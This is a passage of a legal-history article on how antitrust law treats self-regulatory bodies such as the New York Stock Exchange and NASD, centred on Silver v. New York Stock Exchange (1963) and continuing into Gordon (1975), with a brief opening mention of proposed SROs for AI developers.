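# Self-regulatory organizations and implied antitrust immunity after Silver v. New York Stock Exchange

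## How self-regulation by competitors meets antitrust law

A self-regulatory organization (SRO) is a private body that writes rules for its industry and enforces them against the firms in it. The best-known American examples are the stock exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees firms that buy and sell securities for the public. An SRO decides who may join, sets standards of conduct, inspects its members, and fines, suspends or expels those who break the rules. Most of those members compete with one another, and federal antitrust law ordinarily forbids competitors to agree on the terms on which they will do business and to shut out a firm that rejects those terms. For more than sixty years, the Supreme Court has therefore had to decide how much of an SRO's work is exempt from antitrust law because a federal regulatory statute calls for it. The question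 is relevant in 2026 because several groups, including AI companies, have proposed SROs for the developers of the most capable AI models.

### One exchange and one dealer

Congress passed the Sherman Act in 1890, followed in 1914 by the Clayton Act and the act that created the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). All three give little detail, and according to the FTC's guide to them, Congress left the courts to decide which practices are illegal on the facts of each case. Section 1 of the Sherman Act outlaws "every contract, combination, or conspiracy in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would void an ordinary business partnership, since two partners stop competing with each other. The FTC uses that example to explain why the Supreme Court limited the section to unreasonable restraints. Justia's *Antitrust Law Cases Outline* cites *Standard Oil* (1911) for that reading.

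Section 1 applies only to agreements. Suppose twenty brokerage firms own an exchange, and a dealer outside it needs to trade with them. If one firm stops trading with him, it ordinarily breaks no law because, according to the FTC, a company acting on its own may refuse to do business with another. But if the twenty firms agree to stop, they have formed a group boycott, and they can make that agreement without ever discussing him. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the U.S. Supreme Court held an exchange liable for a sanction it imposed without a hearing. The Court reasoned that firms that promise on joining to obey the exchange's orders have already agreed to the boycotts it later directs.

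The dealer's chances then depend on the test the court uses. Under the per se rule, a court condemns certain kinds of agreement, such as price-fixing, without requiring proof of their effects. In 1963 the Supreme Court treated group boycotts the same way. A dealer only had to prove the agreement to establish a violation, and the exchange could not defend itself by showing that its rule was sensible or its procedure careful. In an earlier case, *Fashion Originators' Guild* (1941), a guild of garment makers ran trial and appeal tribunals to decide whether a dress copied a member's design. The Court held that the reasonableness of those methods mattered no more than the reasonableness of a fixed price would in a price-fixing case.

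Under the rule of reason, by contrast, the judge or jury "weighs all of the circumstances of a case", a phrase *The Antitrust Laws* quotes. The exchange may offer evidence that the dealer cheated his customers, or that investors trade more when they trust the firms on the floor. The dealer may answer that he was honest and charged low prices, and that commissions rose after he left.

The line between the two tests has moved since 1963, and an excluded dealer can now rely less on the per se rule. A federal appeals court observed in 2005 that the Supreme Court "has backed away from any reliance upon fixed categories", and the FTC now says an agreed refusal to deal *may* be illegal, especially where the group has market power. Businesses also have little official guidance. The FTC and U.S. Department of Justice have withdrawn their 2000 *Antitrust Guidelines for Collaborations Among Competitors*,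 which said such collaborations are often "procompetitive". In February 2026 the agencies asked for public comment on the need for new guidelines, according to the law firm Cadwalader's *In a Once-In-A-Generation Opportunity, the FTC and DOJ Seek Public Comment* (2026).

The Congressional Research Service's *General Overview of United States Antitrust Law* (2001) lists three kinds of enforcer: the Justice Department, the FTC, and private persons who allege economic injury. Section 4 of the Clayton Act entitles private plaintiffs to three times their damages, and section 16 lets them seek an injunction. If exclusion cost a dealer $2 million in profits, the dealer could recover $6 million. Every firm that an SRO turns away or expels is therefore a possible plaintiff with a strong incentive to sue.

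### Why discipline resembles a boycott

Nearly all of an SRO's tasks look suspect under section 1. Admission standards are an agreement among members to keep some firms out. Conduct rules are an agreement on how to compete, and some of them plainly suppress competition. The FTC, for example, once challenged an organization of store planners whose mandatory code of ethics discouraged members from offering free or discounted design work. Expulsion is an agreement to stop dealing with a former member on the same terms as before. Justice Potter Stewart, who dissented in *Silver*, assumed that "almost every exercise" of an exchange's duty to regulate itself would involve an actual or threatened group boycott. The majority did not dispute this, and acknowledged that self-regulation entails restraints that might well be unreasonable if the securities statute did not authorize them.

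Expelling a member from an SRO resembles a collective refusal to deal in substance as well as form. A member who votes to expel a rival may be protecting the public, his own commissions, or both, and the vote looks the same in each case. But an SRO needs the power to expel, because a rule against cheating customers does little if cheats can ignore it and keep trading. A court that forbade every collective refusal to deal would therefore, in practice, forbid self-regulation.

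### From private club to public duty

New York's brokers were restraining trade long before a statute prohibited it. In May 1792, according to the SEC Historical Society's *The Institution of Experience*, twenty-four of them set a minimum price and favored insiders by pledging to charge at least a quarter of one per cent in commission and to "give a preference to each other in our negotiations". In 1817 the brokers adopted a constitution with seventeen rules on trading, admission and discipline. By 1848 their organization had seventy-five members and, according to the SEC Historical Society, a reputation as a "gentlemen's club". In 1869 the New York Stock Exchange, newly merged with its main competitor, gave all its legislative, judicial and administrative power to a single committee of forty-two.

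Courts mostly declined to interfere with the exchanges' self-regulation. Jennings (1964), in *Self-Regulation in the Securities Industry*, explains that the exchanges avoided incorporation to keep courts out of their affairs. Members of a corporation had statutory rights that a court could protect, while members of a voluntary association had only the rights given by their contract with one another. New York's highest court applied this contract theory to the Stock Exchange in *Belton v. Hatch* (1888). An expelled broker had no recourse in court if the exchange had followed its own rules in good faith. The exchanges also had power over outsiders. They supplied price quotations, which every securities firm needed, only to people they approved, and in 1926 the Supreme Court allowed this on the ground that a private seller of news may choose its customers.

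Officials were slow to lose patience with self-regulation. In 1909 a New York State commission declined to recommend requiring the Stock Exchange to incorporate, expecting the exchange to prevent wrongdoing on its own. Four years later a House committee found that the exchange's authorities had known of manipulation and taken no effective steps against it. The committee recommended federal regulation, but Congress did not act until after the crash of 1929. Even then, according to the SEC Historical Society, the exchange's president, Richard Whitney, told the drafters of the new law that they were interfering with "a perfect institution".

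The first bill would have had the government regulate trading on the exchanges much more directly. John Dickinson, an assistant secretary of commerce in the Roosevelt administration, argued that the government would be overwhelmed if it tried to control so wide a field in the first instance. Jennings reports that he also admitted some truth in the charge that self-regulation was a device for avoiding regulation. Congress compromised in the Securities Exchange Act of 1934. The Act required exchanges to register with the new Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and an exchange could register only if its rules provided for expelling, suspending or disciplining members whose conduct was "inconsistent with just and equitable principles of trade". This turned a club's privilege of disciplining its members into a legal duty. The SEC could order changes to exchange rules on listed subjects,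 from trading hours to commission rates, but it could not review a particular sanction.

William O. Douglas, who became chairman of the SEC in 1937 and later sat on the Supreme Court, gave the best-known description of this division of labor. On May 20, 1938, he told stock exchange firms, as he had told a committee of Congress, that the exchanges should lead and "Government would keep the shotgun, so to speak, behind the door", loaded and oiled, in the hope of never using it. Under pressure from Douglas, the New York Stock Exchange had just adopted a paid president, a professional staff and public representatives on its board. But in 1964 Jennings called the SEC "a rather tame watchdog" and found that it had overridden an exchange's rule only once in thirty years.

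### The Maloney Act and the NASD

The 1934 act left a large part of the securities business unorganized. Many securities were traded "over the counter", between dealers who found each other by telephone and belonged to no exchange. These dealers had regulated themselves under the National Industrial Recovery Act of 1933, which let industries write codes of fair competition that were exempt from the antitrust laws. The investment bankers' code ran for about eighteen months before the Supreme Court struck down the statute in 1935.

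What followed is good evidence of how much the exemption had mattered. The SEC's chairman urged the industry to carry on by voluntary contract. *Self-Regulation and the Maloney Bill* (1938), an industry memorandum, recounts that the industry's lawyers answered that a voluntary body could probably justify its conduct "at the end of long and expensive litigation", but that responsible firms would be unwise to sign up. The prospect of having to prove the plan legal was enough to stop it, even though the lawyers did not think it illegal. A committee then drafted a scheme in which members would share underwriting business and dealer discounts only with other members, knowing that this would need a statute. When the SEC and the committee concluded that Congress would not pass one, the committee removed the restriction, leaving an association that could publish standards but not enforce them.

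Douglas revived the idea in late 1937. At the first meeting on the draft bill, the SEC's staff and the industry's lawyers discussed only its antitrust aspects and the philosophy of self-regulation. In a memorandum to President Roosevelt, Douglas (1938) called direct supervision of so many scattered dealers (more than 9,000, according to Time) "a stupendous task". He estimated that overseeing an industry body would cost the SEC no more than $100,000 a year, and wrote that the bill would have "adequate safeguards against monopolistic practices".

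The Maloney Act became law on June 25, 1938. It allowed dealers to form a national association and allowed that association to adopt the restriction the committee had dropped, which required members to deal with nonmembers only on the terms they gave the general public. Most firms could not trade profitably without the discounts that dealers gave each other, so membership was formally voluntary but nearly compulsory. In return, Congress gave the SEC far more control over the association than it had over the exchanges. The association had to file rule changes before they took effect, and the SEC could disapprove them. Any firm that the association punished or refused to admit could appeal to the SEC, which could cancel or reduce the penalty but not increase it. Such decisions by the exchanges could not be appealed to the SEC until Congress rewrote the statute in 1975.

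For decades, the National Association of Securities Dealers (NASD) was the only body registered under the act. It registered on August 7, 1939, and had 2,616 member firms by the end of that year, according to the SEC Historical Society. By the end of 1962 it had 4,771, or 83 percent of all registered firms. It took the name FINRA in 2007.

### Express exemption and implied immunity

Congress can explicitly settle the conflict between regulation and antitrust law by statute. An express exemption shields conduct from the antitrust laws, as the recovery act did for the industry codes. The Congressional Research Service lists later statutes that deal with antitrust liability in a single field, such as the Soft Drink Interbrand Competition Act and the Local Government Antitrust Act of 1984. A savings clause instead preserves antitrust liability. The federal law on manufactured homes, in the U.S.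 Code (2008), provides that nothing in it exempts from the antitrust laws any conduct that would otherwise be unlawful.

The Securities Exchange Act had no express antitrust exemption for what exchanges did to outsiders or members. An exchange that wanted protection had to argue for implied immunity, meaning that Congress, by creating the regulatory scheme, must have intended to displace antitrust law to some extent without saying so. Courts also call this implied repeal, and they presume against it. In *Silver*, the Supreme Court repeated the "cardinal principle" from its earlier cases that "repeals by implication are not favored". Another 1963 decision, quoted in an opinion on FindLaw, called implied repeals of antitrust law "strongly disfavored".

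Courts are reluctant to infer antitrust immunity partly because making law is Congress's job. Congress has written many express exemptions from the Sherman Act, and a judge who infers another from silence risks repealing part of the statute without a vote by any legislator. Antitrust law and a regulatory statute can also often operate side by side, in which case immunity sacrifices competition without helping the regulatory scheme. The U.S. Supreme Court therefore required "a convincing showing of clear repugnancy" in *United States v. NASD* (1975), meaning a conflict so direct that enforcing one law would defeat the other.

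The presumption also limits how far any immunity extends. *Silver* allowed implied repeal only where it was necessary to make the securities statute work, and "only to the minimum extent necessary". In the example of the twenty firms and the dealer, if Congress has told the exchange to protect investors, a rule against dealing with swindlers has a claim to immunity, because the exchange could hardly do its duty without one. The exchange would have no claim to immunity for an order to cut off an honest dealer who has been winning customers from a board member, because it can police fraud without such an order.

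Under the 1934 act, no agency had the power to tell those two orders apart, so the task fell to the antitrust courts, and the exchanges had to guess how a court would rule. The U.S. Supreme Court conceded that an exchange acted "without guidance and without warning" as to which of its sanctions a judge would later find excessive. Much the same uncertainty had kept the investment bankers from signing a contract in 1935.

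## Silver v. New York Stock Exchange (1963): a sanction without a hearing

Harold J. Silver opened a bond business in Dallas in 1955. By early 1959 his firm, Municipal Securities Company, had sixteen employees and branch offices in four other Texas cities. In 1958 it handled $54.6 million in transactions, nearly all in municipal bonds. That June Silver set up a second firm, Municipal Securities, Inc., to trade corporate securities over the counter. Both firms registered with the SEC and joined the NASD, but neither was a member of the New York Stock Exchange.

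Over-the-counter securities had no trading floor, so a dealer learned the price of one by asking other dealers what they were offering. The fastest way to ask was a private wire, a direct line between two trading desks. According to Judge Frederick van Pelt Bryan, the trial judge in Silver's case, a trader with private wires could collect offers from several firms within seconds by flipping switches. Silver's second firm had ten private wires to exchange members, a telemeter line to a member firm in New York, and the exchange's own stock ticker. The connection also benefited the members, most of whom paid for the lines. When Silver's customers ordered shares listed on the exchange, the member that handled the order kept the whole commission.

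Under the exchange's rules, however, members needed the exchange's consent to keep a wire to a nonmember, and the exchange could order any wire removed at any time. In the summer of 1958 it gave Silver's connections "temporary approval". *Applicability of the Antitrust Laws to the Securities Field* (Nerenberg, 1964) explains that the approval was temporary because the exchange had not finished investigating his character and business reputation.

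On February 12, 1959, the exchange told its members to disconnect Silver. It sent him no warning, and he heard the news the next morning from one of the firms he was connected to. By March 2 all the wires had been disconnected. Silver telephoned the exchange and then traveled to New York, where an official told him that the exchange had a firm policy of not giving reasons. He wrote to the exchange's president, Keith Funston, asking to know the charges and to answer them. Funston replied that Silver could surely "also understand our position in declining to furnish such details". Dallas and New York banks and other dealers wrote to vouch for Silver, but the exchange did not change its position. Silver said that his second firm soon stopped operating and that the first survived on a much smaller scale. In April 1959 he sued for an injunction and triple damages.

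### What the exchange had against him

Silver learned the exchange's reasons only through the lawsuit, and even then not all of them. Bryan's opinion lists four. In 1955 Silver and his wife had begun selling shares in a machinery company about two months after acquiring them, despite stating in writing that they had "no present intention" of selling. Silver had left two companies off a long list of his business connections. In 1953 the Defense Department had suspended the couple's security clearances. The exchange also held a confidential file that, according to its lawyer, contained "scurrilous matter". It would not release the file unless the court ordered it to or the Silvers promised not to sue for defamation.

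None of this persuaded Bryan. The SEC had known about the share sales and acquiesced in them. The exchange had no evidence that the omissions were deliberate or that either company was disreputable. The clearance program had denied people the chance to confront their accusers, and in June 1959 the Supreme Court held it unauthorized. The Defense Department later expunged its action against the Silvers. The exchange offered to show the file to Bryan alone, but he refused to read anything that Silver could not also read and answer, and the exchange never submitted the file.

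Silver might therefore have quickly rebutted at least three of the four charges if someone had told him what they were. This was important to the Supreme Court's reasoning, although the justices declined to examine the charges.

### Two courts and two opposite answers

Bryan ruled for Silver in 1961 without a trial, since nobody disputed the main facts. He held that the Securities Exchange Act gave an exchange duties over its own market in listed securities and over its members' ethical conduct, but no power to decide which over-the-counter dealers its members could do business with. Because the exchange had acted outside its statutory role, the Act could not shield it from antitrust liability, and the agreed refusal to deal was unlawful per se. Bryan permanently barred the exchange from interfering with the wires and left the amount of damages for trial. He also left the ticker for trial,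 because the exchange supplied it directly and might have acted alone in cutting it off.

In April 1962 the Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, reversed him by two votes to one. Judge Paul Hays found no basis in the Act for distinguishing between listed and unlisted securities. He reasoned that a member who cheated customers over the counter also damaged public confidence in the exchange, and that the SEC had long approved of discipline for such conduct. Hays also held that an exchange acting within the general scope of its authority was immune from the Sherman Act, even if its decision in a particular case was arbitrary. He took this test from an 1871 case on the immunity of judges. He worried that exchanges that faced an antitrust suit over every mistaken sanction would be reluctant to discipline anyone.

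Hays wrote that the exchange's procedure in dealing with Silver "may well be characterized as arbitrary", and he suggested that Silver could seek some other kind of judicial review. He sent the case back so that the parties could reconsider it on that basis. Judge Sterry Waterman, dissenting, pointed out that Congress had written an explicit antitrust exemption into the Maloney Act's provisions on dealers' associations. He thought this was a reason to hesitate before finding an unwritten exemption elsewhere in the same legislation.

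Silver died while the appeal was pending, and his widow, Evelyn, took his place as plaintiff. The federal government entered the case in the Supreme Court on her side.

### Goldberg's argument

Justice Arthur Goldberg wrote the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion, issued on May 20, 1963. Setting the securities statute aside at first, he reasoned that the disconnection would plainly be a group boycott and unlawful per se if no other federal law applied. The exchange's members were still willing to trade with Silver by other means, but this was no defense because they had acted together to withhold a valuable service he needed to compete. That would have settled the case against an ordinary trade association, but Goldberg called it "only the beginning, not the end, of inquiry" because the exchange had duties under a federal statute.

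He then rejected Bryan's reading of the Act. An exchange could not register with the SEC unless its rules were adequate "to insure fair dealing and to protect investors", and its members also did a great deal of business off the exchange, accounting for more than half the dollar volume of the over-the-counter market in fiscal 1961. A member that bought from a high-pressure telephone sales operation, or sold to a firm without enough capital, put its customers at risk. Rules about which firms members could have wire connections with were therefore part of the exchange's statutory duty, and they would unavoidably affect nonmembers.

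Hays had concluded that because the rule was authorized, every use of it was immune. Goldberg disagreed, and this step gave the case its lasting importance. A court had to reconcile the two statutes, he reasoned, so antitrust law yielded only to the minimum extent necessary. The exchange needed authority to regulate wires, but that did not mean it needed protection for every disconnection it might order, including those that served no purpose of the Act. The exchange could therefore have a valid rule and still be liable for how it applied that rule to one Dallas dealer.

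The SEC had no power to review particular sanctions, and Goldberg drew two conclusions from this. First, an antitrust suit over a sanction could not conflict with an SEC decision, because the SEC made none. Second, nothing in the regulatory scheme served antitrust law's function of stopping an exchange from using its rules to injure competition without a legitimate reason. Goldberg thought review was compatible with self-regulation and would even help it, since unjustified sanctions would erode public confidence in the exchanges. He found antitrust law "peculiarly appropriate" for this review because it protects firms from being hampered by the combined action of others.

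Goldberg conceded that this left exchanges exposed to antitrust liability, but he wrote that the rule of reason was flexible enough to give an exchange "sufficient breathing space" to do its statutory duty. This seems to conflict with his opening, where he had just called the disconnection unlawful per se, because reasonableness is not a defense under the per se rule. The two passages are easiest to reconcile if a sanction that serves the purposes of the Act escapes the per se rule, so that a court can weigh the exchange's reasons. Goldberg never quite said so, and he did not need to, because he held that the exchange had failed at an earlier point.

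The exchange had failed to justify its sanction because it never told Silver the charges or let him reply. If the Act justified a restraint only as far as its aims required, the exchange's silence had to serve one of those aims. Goldberg found no aim that it served and several that a hearing would serve. An accuser who must state a charge openly is less likely to make one he cannot support. The accused can often correct one-sided information before anyone acts on it, and an exchange that hears both sides is less likely to stray into conduct for which it could be sued. A hearing also leaves a record, without which the exchange "could obscure rather than illuminate the circumstances under which it has acted" and a court would have trouble reviewing the sanction.

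### Where the duty to hold a hearing comes from

The exchange was liable in *Silver* because it had organized a boycott. Its only possible defense was that the Securities Exchange Act authorized the boycott, and the Act authorized no sanction imposed in a fundamentally unfair way. Because the exchange acted without a hearing, Goldberg wrote, it had "not even reached the threshold of justification". Readers often take the case to hold that antitrust law itself obliges private associations to give a hearing before they punish anyone, but Goldberg wrote that the point was "not that the antitrust laws impose the requirement of notice and a hearing".

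The hearing is therefore a condition of the defense. Holding trials did not help the garment makers' guild in the earlier *Fashion Originators* case, because no regulatory statute gave it a defense for the trials to support. An exchange that gives a dealer a scrupulous hearing and then expels him for undercutting its members has met the condition, but it must still justify the sanction. If an association's refusal to deal does not violate antitrust law, the association needs no defense, and antitrust law does not require it to hold a hearing, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Northwest Wholesale Stationers* (1985).

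Two of Goldberg's footnotes contributed to the misreading. Note 16 refers to the safeguards that the antitrust laws "make imperative in cases like this". Note 17 describes notice and a hearing as rights "required under the antitrust laws in the circumstances of today's decision". Both phrases describe an exchange that has already carried out a boycott and must justify it, though either one supports the broader reading if taken alone. Goldberg wrote the sentence in the main text to prevent this confusion. Reardon (1964), in *Antitrust—Clayton Act—Stock Exchange Held Liable under Antitrust Laws*, a law review note published the following January, correctly explained that the exchange lost because it had exceeded its authority under the securities statute, so the Sherman Act applied in the ordinary way.

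The distinction made no practical difference to the exchange. Because it had failed to give Silver a hearing, the Court held it liable without deciding whether the share sales or the clearances might have justified cutting him off.

### Informants and urgent cases

The exchange argued that hearings would do harm because, if it had to reveal its reasons and sources, the people it accused could sue both the exchange and its informants for defamation. Goldberg answered in note 14 that defamation law already gives a qualified privilege to people who pass on information for a proper purpose. Where the privilege did not apply, the exchange could limit its exposure by closing the hearing to everyone but the parties and necessary witnesses, unless the accused asked for an open one. Closing the hearing is a sensible answer to the fear of publicity, but it does less for an informant who is afraid of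 the accused, because the accused still hears the evidence.

In the same note, Goldberg considered the people whom exchanges had disconnected without hearings in earlier years, each of whom might now sue. He expected few of these suits to succeed. Courts have long refused relief to plaintiffs who waive a right or wait too long to assert it, and those doctrines would probably apply to a nonmember who never protested to the exchange. Silver had protested at once and continued to do so. Goldberg described the exchange's duty as giving some form of notice and then a hearing "if timely requested".

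A more serious objection was that investors could lose money while an exchange prepared for a hearing. Goldberg replied in note 15 that the exchange's constitution already guaranteed notice and a hearing to any member accused of breaking the rules. A dishonest member can do at least as much damage as a dishonest outsider, so if the exchange could act fast enough against members, it could also do so against outsiders. Goldberg added that a hearing could be quick. If the suspect was also violating the securities laws, the SEC could ask a federal court for an injunction.

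The comparison with members is strong because the exchange had chosen that procedure for itself. The injunction is a weaker point because it helps only when someone has broken the securities statutes or the SEC's rules, and an exchange may have good reason to distrust a firm that has done neither. Goldberg did not say whether an exchange could cut a firm off in an emergency and hold the hearing a few days later. His assurance that a hearing could come soon enough "to prevent injury to investors" suggests that he expected the hearing first. He did not have to decide, because Silver had been connected for months before the exchange cut him off, and the exchange never offered him a hearing.

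### The case the Court set aside

Note 12 was the footnote that mattered most in later litigation. Goldberg's argument for antitrust review depended on the SEC's inability to review exchange sanctions, and he acknowledged that it would not apply to a body whose sanctions the SEC could review, such as the NASD. A firm that lost its appeal of an NASD sanction at the SEC could go on to a federal court. If exchange sanctions were subject to the same scrutiny, Goldberg wrote, "a different case would arise", and he left that case undecided. He mentioned both agency jurisdiction and the judicial review that follows it, so the note gives no reason to think that an agency's informal interest in an SRO's work would be enough.

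There was already some evidence that the SEC could do the job. The only time it had overridden an exchange's rule, in 1941, it objected to the rule's effect on competition. According to Nerenberg, who worked in the SEC's legal office but was writing in his own name, the New York Stock Exchange had threatened to discipline members who dealt on other exchanges in securities that were also traded on the NYSE. The SEC found the rule an unreasonable restraint on commerce and changed it. In 1963, however, the agency lacked the power to intervene on behalf of a single firm that had been harmed under a valid rule.

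In its *Silver* brief, quoted by Reardon, the government said the SEC "would ordinarily entertain" a substantial complaint from someone adversely affected by an exchange's rule, although no statute or regulation provided for one. Such a complaint might have led the SEC to rewrite the wire rule, but the agency had no authority to reverse the decision to disconnect Silver. Goldberg concluded that Silver did not have to go to the SEC before going to court.

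Later that year, the SEC's *Special Study of Securities Markets* (SEC, 1963) recommended minimum standards of due process for exchange proceedings, including those that affected a nonmember's right to do business with members. It also called SEC review of at least some exchange discipline an "imperative need" that *Silver* had brought to light. Congress added that review in 1975. That year, in a U.S. Supreme Court argument about fixed commission rates, the exchanges' lawyer relied on note 12 to claim immunity, arguing that the SEC's powers over rates made this "the different case which this Court reserved in Silver".

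### Stewart's dissent

Stewart, joined by Justice John Marshall Harlan, agreed with most of the opinion. He accepted that the disconnection would ordinarily be an illegal boycott and that the wire rules fell within the exchange's duty. He also accepted that an exchange might sometimes abuse its rules to injure competition. But he complained that the majority had turned an antitrust case into one about due process in the last five pages of its opinion.

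Stewart's best-known objection is a hypothetical in which an exchange cuts off a man who has been swindling the public, without giving him a hearing, and the man sues. As Stewart understood the majority, the exchange would not be allowed to prove the fraud, even if it could do so with absolute certainty, and the swindler would collect triple damages. Stewart thought this result would defeat the purpose of the securities statute and do nothing for competition.

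The majority did not deny that its rule worked this way. In note 18, Goldberg argued that no later inquiry could reliably establish what a fair hearing would have decided at the time. If plaintiffs had to prove that the sanction was also wrong on its merits, some who deserved to win would lose. He cited a line of state cases, many of them against unions and fraternal societies, in which courts had awarded damages for unfair procedure alone. This argument is convincing for someone in Silver's position, who faced charges that he could probably have answered. It is much less convincing for the swindler, since Stewart assumed that his guilt was certain and a hearing would have changed nothing. The better reply is that an exchange can easily protect itself by holding the hearing, which will be short if the frauds are that easy to prove.

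Even so, triple damages are a heavy penalty for a procedural failure, as Stewart and Reardon both thought. Reardon approved of requiring fair procedure but thought antitrust law was the wrong way to enforce it. He would have left Silver to seek an injunction, ordinary damages for breach of the exchange's duty to treat him fairly, or tort damages for interference with his contracts. Silver had included two tort claims in his suit.

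Stewart proposed a test of good faith in place of the majority's rule. An exchange would be free of antitrust liability for anything it honestly did to carry out its statutory duty. It would still be liable if it conspired with outsiders or tried to monopolize, and members would be liable if they used its machinery to suppress competition. Like Hays, Stewart worried that self-regulation could not work under a "constant threat of antitrust penalties".

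Silver's case shows the difficulty with this test. Funston had assured him that the exchange always investigated carefully and that he had personally reviewed the results, and Funston may well have believed it. But an exchange can act honestly on little evidence. Under Stewart's test, a dealer ruined by its carelessness would have no antitrust claim, and the SEC would have no power to help him. Bad faith is also hard to prove against an exchange that will not give its reasons. Stewart could have answered that a lawsuit brings the reasons out, but the pretrial process in *Silver* uncovered only three of them, and the exchange withheld the fourth, the confidential file, to the end.

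Stewart's other objections were about who should decide. The parties had neither briefed nor argued what procedure an exchange owes to an outsider, he said, and the majority had no answer to that. He also thought the question belonged to Congress and the SEC, which had not ignored it. The SEC studied exchange discipline in 1935 and recommended reforms, which the New York exchange adopted voluntarily. In 1941 the SEC asked Congress for power over the exchanges' disciplinary rules, and Congress did nothing. Representatives of the exchange had testified that they informally reported all their disciplinary actions to the SEC. Goldberg replied in note 16 that the SEC probably could have ordered the exchange to hold hearings for nonmembers but had not, so a court that required them was not contradicting the agency. Stewart's history shows that the SEC paid attention to exchange discipline, but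 in almost thirty years this had not given someone like Silver a right to a hearing.

### The standard for a sanction after a fair hearing

The Court did not say how a judge should review the exchange's decision if it had given Silver a hearing and still disconnected him. Goldberg listed the possible standards as "arbitrariness, good faith, reasonableness, or some other measure" and put off the choice until a case required it. Nerenberg wrote that the Court had "finessed" the broader question of how antitrust law applied to the securities business by deciding the case on procedural grounds.

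An exchange that held hearings would be nearly as safe as Stewart wanted under a good-faith standard, but under a reasonableness standard a jury might second-guess each sanction, and the exchange would owe triple damages if the jury disagreed. Goldberg had predicted that fair procedure would make antitrust liability less likely, and it probably would, because hearings prevent mistakes. But an exchange that held hearings still could not tell its members how much a court would defer to the result.

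The New York Stock Exchange responded partly by giving up the powers at issue. It had suspended its rule on approving private wires in September 1961, three months after Bryan's opinion. According to Jennings, after the Supreme Court's decision it also stopped refusing ticker service to nonmembers, and anyone could have a ticker at the standard rate. Courts therefore had to work out the *Silver* standard in other kinds of disputes. In *Cowen v. New York Stock Exchange* (1967), the Second Circuit held that a man's discharge under an exchange rule fell within the purposes of the Securities Exchange Act and was justified under *Silver*. The judges added that courts had upheld similar refusals to deal even where no statute imposed a duty of self-regulation, citing a golfer's unsuccessful suit against the Professional Golfers' Association.

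## Gordon and United States v. NASD (1975): immunity for supervised price rules

*Silver* left open whether antitrust law would apply to an exchange whose conduct the SEC could review. A great deal of money depended on the answer for the exchanges, because the SEC had power over the minimum commissions that their members charged. New York's brokers had first agreed on a minimum in 1792, and the New York Stock Exchange still enforced one. The U.S. Supreme Court settled the question for commissions in *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange, Inc.* (1975). *Gordon* quotes a former president of the exchange who called undercutting the minimum "one of the most infamous crimes" a member could commit against his fellows. In 1913 a House committee reported that the exchange suspended a member for one to five years for a first offense and expelled him for a second.

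In any other business, competitors who agreed on a minimum price would be fixing prices, which is unlawful per se. In 1927 the Supreme Court held that such an agreement was illegal even if the price was reasonable. The exchange's schedule was also crude because it based the charge on a round lot of 100 shares and gave no volume discount until the SEC pressed for one in 1968. A pension fund that bought 10,000 shares therefore paid a hundred times as much as a person who bought 100, though the broker did much less than a hundred times the work. Jason Zweig's *The Day Wall Street Changed Forever* (2015) reports that brokers regularly took 2 percent or more of a typical trade.

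### Kaplan and Ricci

In November 1967 the Supreme Court declined to hear *Kaplan v. Lehman Brothers*, an early challenge to fixed commissions. Shareholders of five mutual funds had sued the exchange and five of its members for price-fixing, and a federal appeals court had ruled against them in a two-page opinion. Chief Justice Earl Warren dissented, writing that investors were paying more than $1.2 billion a year in commissions at the uniform minimum rate, about $100 million of it through mutual funds.

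The exchange argued in its defense that section 19(b)(9) of the Securities Exchange Act let the SEC alter exchange rules on "the fixing of reasonable rates of commission". The investors replied, in Warren's summary, that the SEC could choose not to review rates at all, that the Act did not tell it to enforce competition when it did, and that nothing in the Act or in the way the exchange worked required a minimum rate. Warren took no final position on these arguments, but he called the appeals court's reasoning a "blunderbuss approach" that fell far short of the careful weighing *Silver* demanded.

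In January 1973 the Court decided *Ricci v. Chicago Mercantile Exchange*, which resembled *Silver* but involved a different regulator. According to the opinion, a trader named Ricci had bought a membership in the futures exchange with money borrowed from a member firm. He alleged that in February 1969 the exchange transferred the membership to someone else at the firm's request, without notice or a hearing, relying on an authorization he had already revoked. He could not trade for three weeks, until he bought another membership at a considerably higher price.

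Unlike the SEC in *Silver*, the Commodity Exchange Commission apparently had authority to order an exchange to obey its own rules. By five votes to four, the Supreme Court put Ricci's antitrust suit on hold so that the agency could first consider whether the exchange had followed its rules. Justice Byron White, writing for the majority, said the agency could not decide whether the exchange was immune, but its findings would help the court decide. If the exchange had broken its rules, it would have no regulatory defense. If it had followed them, the court could better judge whether antitrust law should punish conduct that an apparently valid rule allowed.

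Justice Thurgood Marshall, dissenting, thought this confused two questions. The agency could say whether an exchange had followed its rules, but not whether the rules served a legitimate purpose, and only the second question mattered under *Silver*. The New York Stock Exchange had lost that case even though its own rules allowed it to cut Silver off without a hearing. Marshall also pointed out that Ricci could not make the agency open a case, had no guaranteed right to take part in one, and could not collect damages from it.

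In December 1973 the U.S. Supreme Court applied *Ricci* to two more suits against the Chicago exchange. But *Ricci* addressed only the question of when courts should wait for an agency. Chief Justice Warren Burger, who had joined White's opinion in *Ricci*, wrote separately to stress that the case did not settle whether an agency's decision would block an antitrust suit.

### The investors' suit in Gordon

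Richard Gordon sued the New York and American stock exchanges and two brokerage firms, Merrill Lynch and Bache, in early 1971 on behalf of a class of small investors. He asked for $1.5 billion in triple damages. Two lower courts dismissed his claim because the SEC supervised commission rates. In the Supreme Court, the Justice Department supported Gordon, while the SEC supported the exchanges.

On June 26, 1975, the justices ruled unanimously for the exchanges in *Gordon*. Justice Harry Blackmun wrote that this was the "different case" *Silver* had reserved. In *Silver*, the SEC had no power over the removal of one dealer's wires, but the statute listed commission rates among twelve subjects on which the SEC could order an exchange to change its rules. Congress wrote that list seven years after the Supreme Court held that a reasonable price was no defense to price-fixing. A power to supervise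 "reasonable" fixed rates would have been pointless if antitrust law prohibited every fixed rate.

Blackmun also relied heavily on how the SEC had used the power. He conceded that it had done little in the early years. In 1958, however, it began to study whether the rates were reasonable, and the New York exchange soon agreed to reduce some of them. The SEC criticized the rate structure in its 1963 *Special Study* and obtained the volume discount in 1968. It then opened large orders to competition in stages, starting in 1971 with the portion of an order above $500,000 and lowering the threshold to $300,000 in 1972.

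In September 1973 the SEC let the New York Stock Exchange raise its rates by 15 percent on orders between $5,000 and $300,000, but announced that it would end fixed rates after April 1975 if the exchanges did not. The New York exchange refused to end them. On January 23, 1975, according to the SEC Historical Society's *In the Midst of Revolution*, the SEC adopted the rule abolishing fixed rates for nonmember investors, effective May 1.

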